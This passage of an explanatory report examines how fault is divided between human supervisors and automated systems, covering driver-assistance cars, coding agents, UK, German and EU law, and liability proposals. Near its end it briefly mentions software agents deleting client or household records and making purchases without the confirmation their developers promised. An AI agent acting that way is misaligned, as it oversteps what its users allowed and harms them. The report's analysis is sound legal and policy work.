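Jurors, however, only hear about the system afterwards. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) reports an experiment with pairs of people, in which one used an automated system and the other watched. The two generally gave similar assessments, but users tended to blame the system rather than their own limitations for bad outcomes, and observers gave too little weight to the system's capabilities when judging the user's responsibility. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may hold users responsible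 for bad outcomes even when they were right to trust the system. Jurors could easily make the same mistake.

### Judging a single decision

In 2011, the bank UBS lost over $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring such a warning, since many warning systems produce a lot of false alarms.

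Entropy can't answer this, because it depends on how often different outcomes occur and an inquiry has only one event to examine. Douer and Meyer therefore propose two other measures. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. It compares three estimates of the probability of danger, based on the system's information, the human's own observations, and both together:

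human information share = *D*(both, system) ÷ [*D*(both, system) + *D*(both, human)].

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

The other measure is how reasonable the decision was, given what the person knew. If *U* is the expected value of the chosen action and *U*\* is that of the best one available,

reasonableness = *e*^(*U* − *U*\*).

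In their example, 20% of cases are real threats. A system flags one case, which raises the probability of a threat to 72%. The person's own observation would by itself put it at 1%, and the best estimate from both is 8%. The person dismisses the warning, but the threat turns out to be real. The person's information share is 79%, yet the decision scores 1 for reasonableness because dismissing the warning had the higher expected value. Someone can therefore contribute most of the information behind a harmful decision without being at fault.

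The reasonableness score is hard to use for anything but a perfect decision, because it depends on the units. An action worth $1,000 less than the best one scores 37% if the calculation uses thousands of dollars, and almost zero if it uses dollars. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that most scores are close to 0 or 1, which they attribute to the exponential function. A court would still have to decide how unreasonable a bad decision was.

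### Dividing a braking failure among suppliers

In *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi propose a method that carmakers could write into contracts with their parts suppliers. It compares each component with its specification and looks for the causes of the failure, where a cause is a smallest set of components that would have prevented the failure if they had all met their specifications. Within each set, a component's contribution is how severe the failure would still have been if everything else in the set had been fixed. The method averages each component's contributions and scales the averages to add up to 100%.

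In one example, an automatic braking system applies a force of 326 units, when 250 or more counts as a failure. The speedometer and radar both read too high. Fixing only the speedometer reduces the force to 262, and fixing only the radar reduces it to 297.5, so neither is enough. Fixing both reduces it to 239.5. The speedometer's contribution is the 47.5 units above 250 that remain when only the radar is fixed, and the radar's is the 12 units that remain when only the speedometer is fixed. The speedometer's supplier therefore bears about 80% of the liability, and the radar's supplier about 20%.

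The control unit also adds more force than its specification allows, but its supplier pays nothing. Fixing both the control unit and the speedometer would have reduced the force to 253, just above the limit. If the limit had been 254, the control unit would have been part of a cause, and its supplier would have had to pay. Small differences can therefore matter as much here as under a 50% bar.

The time needed to calculate Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of components. The new method is faster because it considers only small sets of components. In tests on thousands of randomly generated systems, it gave the same answer as the Shapley value in at least three-quarters of cases. The systems were simple simulations with 5 to 14 components, not records of real crashes.

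The method divides liability among the parts of a car, not between the car and its driver. Extending it to drivers would require specifying what a driver should do, such as how soon to brake after a warning. Contracts can specify how accurate a radar must be, but no comparable document exists for human attention. Aryan and colleagues also leave manufacturers' design flaws to future work. The main claims in *Benavides* were about design, including where Tesla allowed Autopilot to operate, so the method would not have covered much of that case.

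### What the formulas leave out

An engineer who approves a bad command out of fatigue and one who approves it to spite the client can make the same causal contribution, but most people would blame the second far more. Chockler and Halpern deliberately exclude intentions, and the basic Shapley value doesn't include them either. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) adjusts blame for what each party could be expected to know, which accounts for only part of the difference. A weighted Shapley value can account for malice, but only if a jury first assigns it a number.

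Companies also rarely know how many dangerous errors their reviewers miss, because they usually discover a miss only when it causes harm. And the rate can change within a day. If *r* followed the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers, which fell from about 17% to about 5%, a careless reviewer's share would fall from 8.5% to 2.5% over a session.

The calculation also needs a baseline for the agent. The illustration assumed that a properly designed agent would never have made the error. Suppose instead that it would have made the error half the time, and that *r* is 0.9. The reviewer's Shapley share rises from 45% to 67.5%, and the agent's side bears 27.5%. The other 5% is the expected loss if everybody had behaved properly, so it isn't due to anyone's failure. A developer therefore benefits from persuading a court that such errors are unavoidable, just as a reviewer benefits from persuading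 it that they are hard to notice.

### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

Economists usually ask a different question about liability, which is how it can encourage people to prevent accidents at the lowest cost. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which happened to involve an absent supervisor. A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours and so wasn't there to report the leak. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

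*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. The court held that the barge's owner should have had someone on board during working hours and had to bear part of the loss.

Most precautions only reduce the probability of harm, so the cost of a precaution should be compared with how much it reduces the expected loss. When two parties can take care, the best combination of precautions minimises the sum of both parties' costs and the remaining expected loss.

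Suppose, for illustration, that each car with Level 2 automation has a 1 in 1,000 chance over its life of a crash that costs $1,000,000, so the expected loss is $1,000 per car. For $100, the developer can fit a camera that monitors the driver's attention and prevents 40% of these crashes. The driver can also make a special effort, beyond ordinary care, to stay alert for 1,000 hours of automated driving. This prevents half of the remaining crashes but costs the driver the equivalent of $1 an hour.

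| Precaution | Cost per car | Expected crash loss | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Attention monitor | $100 | $600 | $700 |
| Extra vigilance | $1,000 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Both | $1,100 | $300 | $1,400 |

The monitor is clearly worth fitting, and the extra vigilance isn't worth the effort, with or without the monitor. Under the Hand formula, the developer would be negligent for leaving out the monitor, but the driver would not be negligent for failing to be extra vigilant. This wouldn't excuse a driver who uses a phone, because putting a phone away takes very little effort.

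How a court divides the loss affects whether the developer fits the monitor. If the developer is strictly liable for a fixed share of all crash losses, it saves that share of the $400 in losses the monitor prevents. Fitting the $100 monitor therefore saves the developer money only if its share is above 25%. If juries always put 80% of the fault on drivers, the developer would save only $80 in liability and would lose money by fitting the monitor.

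Negligence gives the developer a stronger incentive, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts treat the monitor as reasonable care, fitting it saves the developer its entire share of the $1,000, so even a share of just over 10% is enough to make the monitor worthwhile. The exact division of fault then matters less than whether courts identify the right precautions. Courts need to know how many crashes a monitor prevents to do that, and the developer is usually in the best position to find out.

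Even with the monitor, $600 of expected losses per car remain. Under a negligence rule, the victims bear these losses if nobody was negligent. Making the developer bear them instead would give it a reason to look for better sensors or a better monitor, whereas a pedestrian can do much less to prevent the next crash.

### Whether protected drivers would take less care

Making the developer pay for everything could make drivers less careful, because someone else would bear the cost. Economists call this moral hazard. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) uses game theory to model how human drivers, a manufacturer of autonomous vehicles and a lawmaker respond to one another under comparative negligence. In its numerical simulations, human drivers could become less careful if they thought the roads had become safer. The paper concludes that a well-designed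 liability rule is crucial for society to benefit from the technology.

The human drivers in this model share the road with autonomous vehicles but don't supervise them, and the results come from simulations rather than real drivers. Still, a Level 2 driver who believes that the car will prevent a crash, or that its maker will pay for one, has a similar reason to take less care.

This risk is a good argument against freeing drivers from all liability, but it doesn't show that a larger share would make them much more attentive. Drivers already know they could die in a crash, and many use their phones anyway. Insurance also pays for much of the harm they cause. The threat of liability might persuade some people to put their phones away, which is a deliberate choice. It is less likely to stop their minds from wandering after an hour, since urging people to concentrate did not prevent the vigilance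 decrement in Mackworth's experiments.

Software engineers often have even less money at stake, because their employer normally pays for their mistakes. Assigning the engineer a larger share of the fault would then mostly affect the firm. The firm could give the agent less access or send the engineer fewer approval prompts, which would probably prevent more harm than telling the engineer to be careful. It could also discipline whoever clicked "approve".

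## Should legislation fix the split in advance?

Legislation works best when a system has a mode that needs no human supervision and there is a clear record of when that mode is on. A legislature can then decide in advance who is responsible in each mode. This is much harder for a Level 2 car or a coding agent, because the human and the machine share the work throughout.

The main advantage of dividing fault case by case is that the result can reflect what each person did. A jury can treat a driver who was looking for a phone differently from one who was watching the road. But the process is slow and hard to predict. George McGee's crash happened in 2019, the jury gave its verdict in 2025, and Tesla's appeal is still pending. A rule based on the mode of operation would assign fault mostly by who or what was driving at the time. Users would know in advance when they could be liable, and insurers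 could set prices more easily, but the rule would treat careful and careless users of the same mode alike.

### Britain's user-in-charge

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* distinguishes automated cars from others by whether a person must monitor the driving. The government may authorise a car as automated only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car can't qualify, however well it drives, because it needs a driver to watch the road. Each authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer, that has the money and competence to take responsibility for how the car drives.

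Suppose an authorised car can drive itself on motorways but needs a person for the rest of the journey. A driver who switches the feature on becomes the "user-in-charge", a role described in the Department for Transport's December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. The user must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat, but doesn't have to look at the road. They may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car needs them, but not a mobile phone. This distinction is sensible because holding a device delays a take-over much more than a hands-free task does.

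While the feature is on, the user can't commit an offence arising from the way the car is driven. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), extends this immunity to some events after the user takes over. If the car creates a dangerous situation and then hands back control, the user is liable only if their own driving falls below that of a careful and competent driver. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before McGee's crash. If an authorised car did this, its user would not be guilty of an offence that nobody could have avoided in the time left.

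The immunity doesn't cover drunkenness, unpaid tolls or illegal parking after the user has walked away. It also doesn't protect someone who has tampered with the car so that it will drive itself where it shouldn't.

As the motorway exit approaches, the car issues a "transition demand", which gives the user a fixed period to take control. The government must set requirements to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

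- any legal user, including a disabled one, can perceive the demand
- the period is long enough for the user to prepare and take over
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
- the car gives another alert when the period ends
- the car deals safely with a user who still hasn't responded.

The Act doesn't set the length of the period. The Department describes ten seconds as the international benchmark, which comes from a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping. Under that regulation, a car whose driver doesn't respond must bring itself to a safe stop. A newer draft UN regulation sets no minimum and leaves manufacturers to justify their own figure.

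By the rough estimate given earlier, about 1% of drivers who were reading would not have begun to act after ten seconds. That would be 10,000 drivers in a million handovers, so a reliable safe stop probably matters more than a few extra seconds of warning.

### When the user does not respond

The user's immunity ends when the transition period does. The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), say that the user is then responsible for the outcome of not taking back control. But the immunity continues for an offence that results from the car breaching the requirement to deal safely with an unresponsive user. For example, if the car should slow down and stop but instead swerves across two lanes, the user would not be guilty of an offence caused by the swerve, even if they had ignored the demand to take back control.

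The burden of proof is less generous to defendants. Those who rely on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If they argue that the car mishandled their failure to respond, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Either way, they will probably need the car's data. The Law Commissions, which advised the government on the legislation, recommended that cars record when the feature switches on or off, when they issue a transition demand, and when they detect a collision.

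A fixed period also creates an abrupt cutoff. A user might be immune for something the car does after 9.9 seconds but not after 10.1. This is less worrying than a 50% bar on compensation, because the user has had a warning and the victim's payment doesn't depend on the exact second.

The more serious objection is that the Act relies on a handover that people may be bad at. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* points out that someone who isn't engaged in driving is less aware of the road and less able to retake control safely. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, recommend training and licensing users, and testing transition demands empirically to make sure users can take control. The Department asked for information on this point in its call for evidence, more than a year after Parliament passed the Act.

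### The insurer pays first

The immunity concerns criminal offences, while the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* covers compensation. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay for deaths, injuries and most damage to other property. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was negligent or that the car was defective. The insurer can then claim from anyone else who was liable to the victim.

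Suppose a car driving itself injures a pedestrian, who loses £1,000,000 but was 20% at fault for stepping into the road. The insurer pays £800,000. If a defect made the manufacturer liable to the pedestrian for the same amount, the insurer can recover all of it from the manufacturer. The pedestrian doesn't have to wait while the two companies argue about the software, which may take years.

The person in the driving seat can claim too, whereas compulsory motor insurance normally covers only a driver's liability to others. The court can reduce the award for that person's carelessness, which it weighs against the car's behaviour, treated as the insurer's fault. They receive nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it wasn't appropriate. An insurer may also exclude claims by an insured person who made prohibited changes to the software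 or failed to install a safety-critical update.

Interface overstates the 2018 Act's effect when it describes the Act as protecting users from civil claims. The insurer's liability under the Act leaves everyone else's intact, so a careless user could still be liable, although a victim who can claim against an insurer has little reason to sue the user.

### What is in force in Britain

The 2018 Act's insurance rules have been in force since April 2021, but they apply only to cars that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. Most of the 2024 Act still needs further regulations to take effect. The government can't authorise any cars until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and the consultation on a draft closed on 9 September 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected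 date for full implementation. Until the government authorises a car, nobody can be a user-in-charge or claim the immunity.

Some other parts of the 2024 Act have taken effect. According to Digital Policy Alert, two sections that took effect on 1 January 2026 extend existing offences to cover tampering with a vehicle's software and installing unsuitable software. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that a permit scheme for automated passenger services began on 15 May. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a car to UK users unless the government has listed or authorised it. This should make it harder to sell a Level 2 car with a name that encourages its driver to stop watching the road.

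London's first robotaxi service, which Uber and the British company Wayve launched on 3 September 2026, doesn't use the new scheme. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must therefore sit behind the wheel, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software drives. These drivers have much the same job that Rafaela Vasquez had in Tempe. The new law will eventually protect only people who don't have to watch the road, so it does nothing for these drivers.

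### Germany's duty to notice

A 2017 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act lets a driver turn away from the road while a highly or fully automated system drives, provided the driver stays alert enough to take over without undue delay. The driver must take over when the system prompts it, or when the driver recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. For example, a driver who hears a tyre burst must take over even without a prompt.

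The person who switches on the system is still legally the driver and is liable for an accident unless they show that they were not at fault. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable to outsiders regardless of fault. Compulsory insurance covers both. For automated driving, the law doubles the usual limits on this liability, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. The car must record when control passes between driver and system and when the system prompts the driver to take over.

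An injured pedestrian is well protected in both countries. The supervisor is better off in Britain, where the 2018 Act also covers their own injuries. Germany's strict liability for keepers doesn't normally extend to an injured driver. The German duty to notice obvious problems is reasonable, since a car can fail without detecting the fault, but it requires a court to decide what was obvious to someone who was allowed to look away. British law avoids that question by accepting that users will sometimes miss things they could have noticed.

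A 2021 German law on driverless vehicles in approved areas creates the role of "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre remotely. The supervisor is in a much better position than Vasquez was, because they don't have to watch the vehicle continuously and the keeper's insurance must cover their liability.

### Defective products in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies through national implementing laws to products marketed from 9 December 2026.

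The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. This would have helped the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, who had trouble getting crash data from Tesla.

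Another presumption helps claimants when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant must first show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, writes that the court must presume that the AI caused the harm, but omits what the claimant must first show.

The Directive treats a supervisor's carelessness differently depending on who is hurt. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced. If the victim was also at fault, or is responsible for someone who was, a court may reduce the award or refuse it. If the Directive had applied in *Benavides*, a finding of defect would have made Tesla liable for the full $129 million in compensation, less anything McGee had already paid, instead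 of 33% of it. Tesla could then have tried to recover part of that from McGee. If McGee had been the one injured, a court could have reduced or refused his award because of his carelessness.

The Directive therefore protects outsiders from arguments about the supervisor's share without fixing that share, and leaves the manufacturer to pursue the supervisor under national law.

The Directive would do little for most victims of software agents. Only individuals can claim, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. The client in the invented case would get nothing for the $1,000,000 of business records. A family whose agent deleted their household archive could claim the cost of restoring it, though perhaps not in full if one of them had approved the deletion.

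The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped victims with negligence claims. For instance, if the deployer of a high-risk system had failed to use or monitor it according to its instructions, a court could have presumed that this failure caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still determines how poor supervision affects a negligence claim.

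### The EU's duty to make oversight possible

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act regulate supervision before anything goes wrong. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Supervisors must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign supervisors who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

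The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Htin complains that laws like this require human oversight without ensuring that people are capable of it. This is a little unfair, since Article 26 does require competence and support. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier make a more precise criticism in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They point out that the Act puts the duty concerning automation bias mainly on developers, although the bias also depends on the setting people work in. A developer can't control how many cases a deployer gives each reviewer, or whether a manager objects when someone overrides the system.

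Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether requiring awareness is enough. Such a requirement is hard to enforce, because a regulator can check a training course more easily than a reviewer's state of mind. And a reviewer who knows about the bias may still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both developers and deployers be accountable. This would be an improvement if the standards required deployers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

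Neither article divides damages, though a court might treat a breach as evidence of negligence. They also don't cover this report's two main examples, because the Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle-safety law and an ordinary coding agent that tidies up files isn't a high-risk system.

### A legal role for the supervisor

*Human Liability in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachum-Twaig and Perl, 2025) proposes a legal role of "supervisor" for the human in a Level 3 car. The supervisor's liability would depend on whether the car had provided adequate alerts and data about the road and its own condition. The case for this is strong because fatigue, over-reliance and a lack of information all make it harder to intervene, and the manufacturer can do more than the driver about at least the lack of information. The rule would also give manufacturers a reason to improve their warnings.

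The word "adequate" would leave much of the uncertainty in place, because courts would still need to decide how much warning a reasonable person needs. A ten-second alert is adequate for most people who are reading but not for someone who has fallen asleep, and a car can't warn of a hazard it hasn't detected. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by testing each type of alert on ordinary drivers and publishing the results before the car goes on sale.

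### Duties on the deployer

Htin would focus on the organisation that puts a person in the loop. This deployer would be negligent if it didn't design the work around what people can do. It might need to slow the person down at important moments, for example by having a judge write down a reason for a sentence before seeing the computer's risk score. It would also have to train people for failures. Htin compares this to the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots didn't notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle had malfunctioned.

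This puts the duty on someone who can carry it out. An engineer can't reduce the number of approval prompts if the firm has set the policy, but the firm can. Htin also argues that specific duties would make the Hand formula easier to apply, since a court can estimate the cost of a training course more easily than the burden of constant attention.

But a deployer could do everything on the list without catching more errors. Htin would make it a breach of duty to use an opaque system for high-stakes work without aids that help people interpret its output. Such aids may not work, since explanations didn't help Kaufman and Murali's programmers overall. Htin would also treat developers' compliance with a recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care, which could reward good paperwork. A duty to test supervisors with planted errors, and to change the job if they miss too many, would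 be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. This duty wouldn't help private motorists, who have no deployer.

### Liability by level of autonomy

Interface proposes five levels of autonomy for software agents, modelled on the UK's treatment of cars. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and liability stays largely with the user. At levels 3 and 4, liability begins to move to the developers and integrators. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and the developer bears most of the liability. Interface intends the levels to help courts assess reasonable care, so it doesn't assign a percentage of liability to each.

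The proposal is attractive because it ties liability to control. Someone who can't see or stop what an agent is doing shouldn't bear most of the loss. It also lets prompts or override controls shift responsibility back to users, if they are able and required to intervene.

However, under a simple scale of autonomy, a developer could lower its liability by adding approval prompts. An agent that asks for approval of every command looks like one with little autonomy under close supervision, even if its users approve nearly everything. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check was a much better safeguard than user approval, so the scale might penalise the developer for choosing the safer design. A court could avoid this by asking how much the supervisor could have prevented, but then the level of autonomy would have little effect on how fault is divided.

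### Compensation without fault

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three approaches to harm by AI agents. The "stick" is ordinary tort liability. The "carrot" is immunity from liability for companies that accept measures such as outside audits. The "net" is a no-fault scheme that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Haykel, who works for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests combining them.

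A no-fault scheme would suit losses too small to sue over, like the $31.43 that OpenAI's Operator agent spent on groceries. It would also help when nobody was negligent. Haykel points out that agents may cause harm even without grossly negligent design, because today's safeguards aren't completely reliable. Supervisors would also have less to fear, because a victim could be paid without proving that the supervisor was at fault.

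The strongest objection to a common fund is that if it pays for every loss, a developer with a dangerous product saves little by fixing it. Basing each company's contributions on its record would restore some of the incentive, but administrators would then need to work out which company's product had caused each loss. They would also need to define a loss, because an injury is usually easy to recognise, but a user who regrets a purchase may sincerely believe that the agent misunderstood. Britain's 2018 Act avoids part of the problem, because insurers can still pursue whoever was responsible.

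### Agents without a moment of handover

A car with a user-in-charge has one driver at a time, and its records can show who that was. Control over software work is harder to divide. An engineer writes the instructions, the agent chooses the commands, and the engineer approves some of them while an automated check approves others. The agent may start a second agent while the engineer is still reading the first one's prompt. If a client's records are deleted, the cause may be an instruction from an hour earlier or an access setting from the previous month. A rule based only on who was in control at the moment of deletion would not account for either cause.

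A car that gets no answer to a transition demand is still moving and must find a safe way to stop, whereas an unanswered approval prompt does no harm. The usual problem with prompts is that people approve them too readily. A law that made users responsible for everything they approved would be clear and easy to apply, but it would put the whole loss on the engineer for a mistake that most of Anthropic's testers made.

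The UK's conditions for a valid transition demand are more useful here than its division into modes. A legislature could provide that an approval counts against a supervisor only if the prompt gave them a fair chance to refuse. The prompt would have to describe the command's effect in plain language, mark anything irreversible, and not arrive among hundreds of routine requests. The developer would be responsible for the wording and the deployer for the number of prompts. A court wouldn't assign an engineer any fault for approving a prompt that failed these conditions, but it would still have to decide how much to assign to one who ignored a prompt that met them.

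The insurer-pays rule would also transfer fairly well, because the victim wouldn't need to know which mode the agent was in. The deployer's insurer could pay the client and then claim from the developer. But a car crash injures a limited number of people, whereas one faulty update to a popular agent could delete records at thousands of firms on the same day. A compulsory scheme would therefore probably need a cap on each claim, and might have to start with injuries and lost data before covering bad contracts like Sebastian Heyneman's.

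Unauthorised purchases could be handled with a simpler rule. If an agent spends a consumer's money without the confirmation its developer promised, a law could require the developer to refund the consumer, so nobody would have to calculate the user's share of the fault for not watching.
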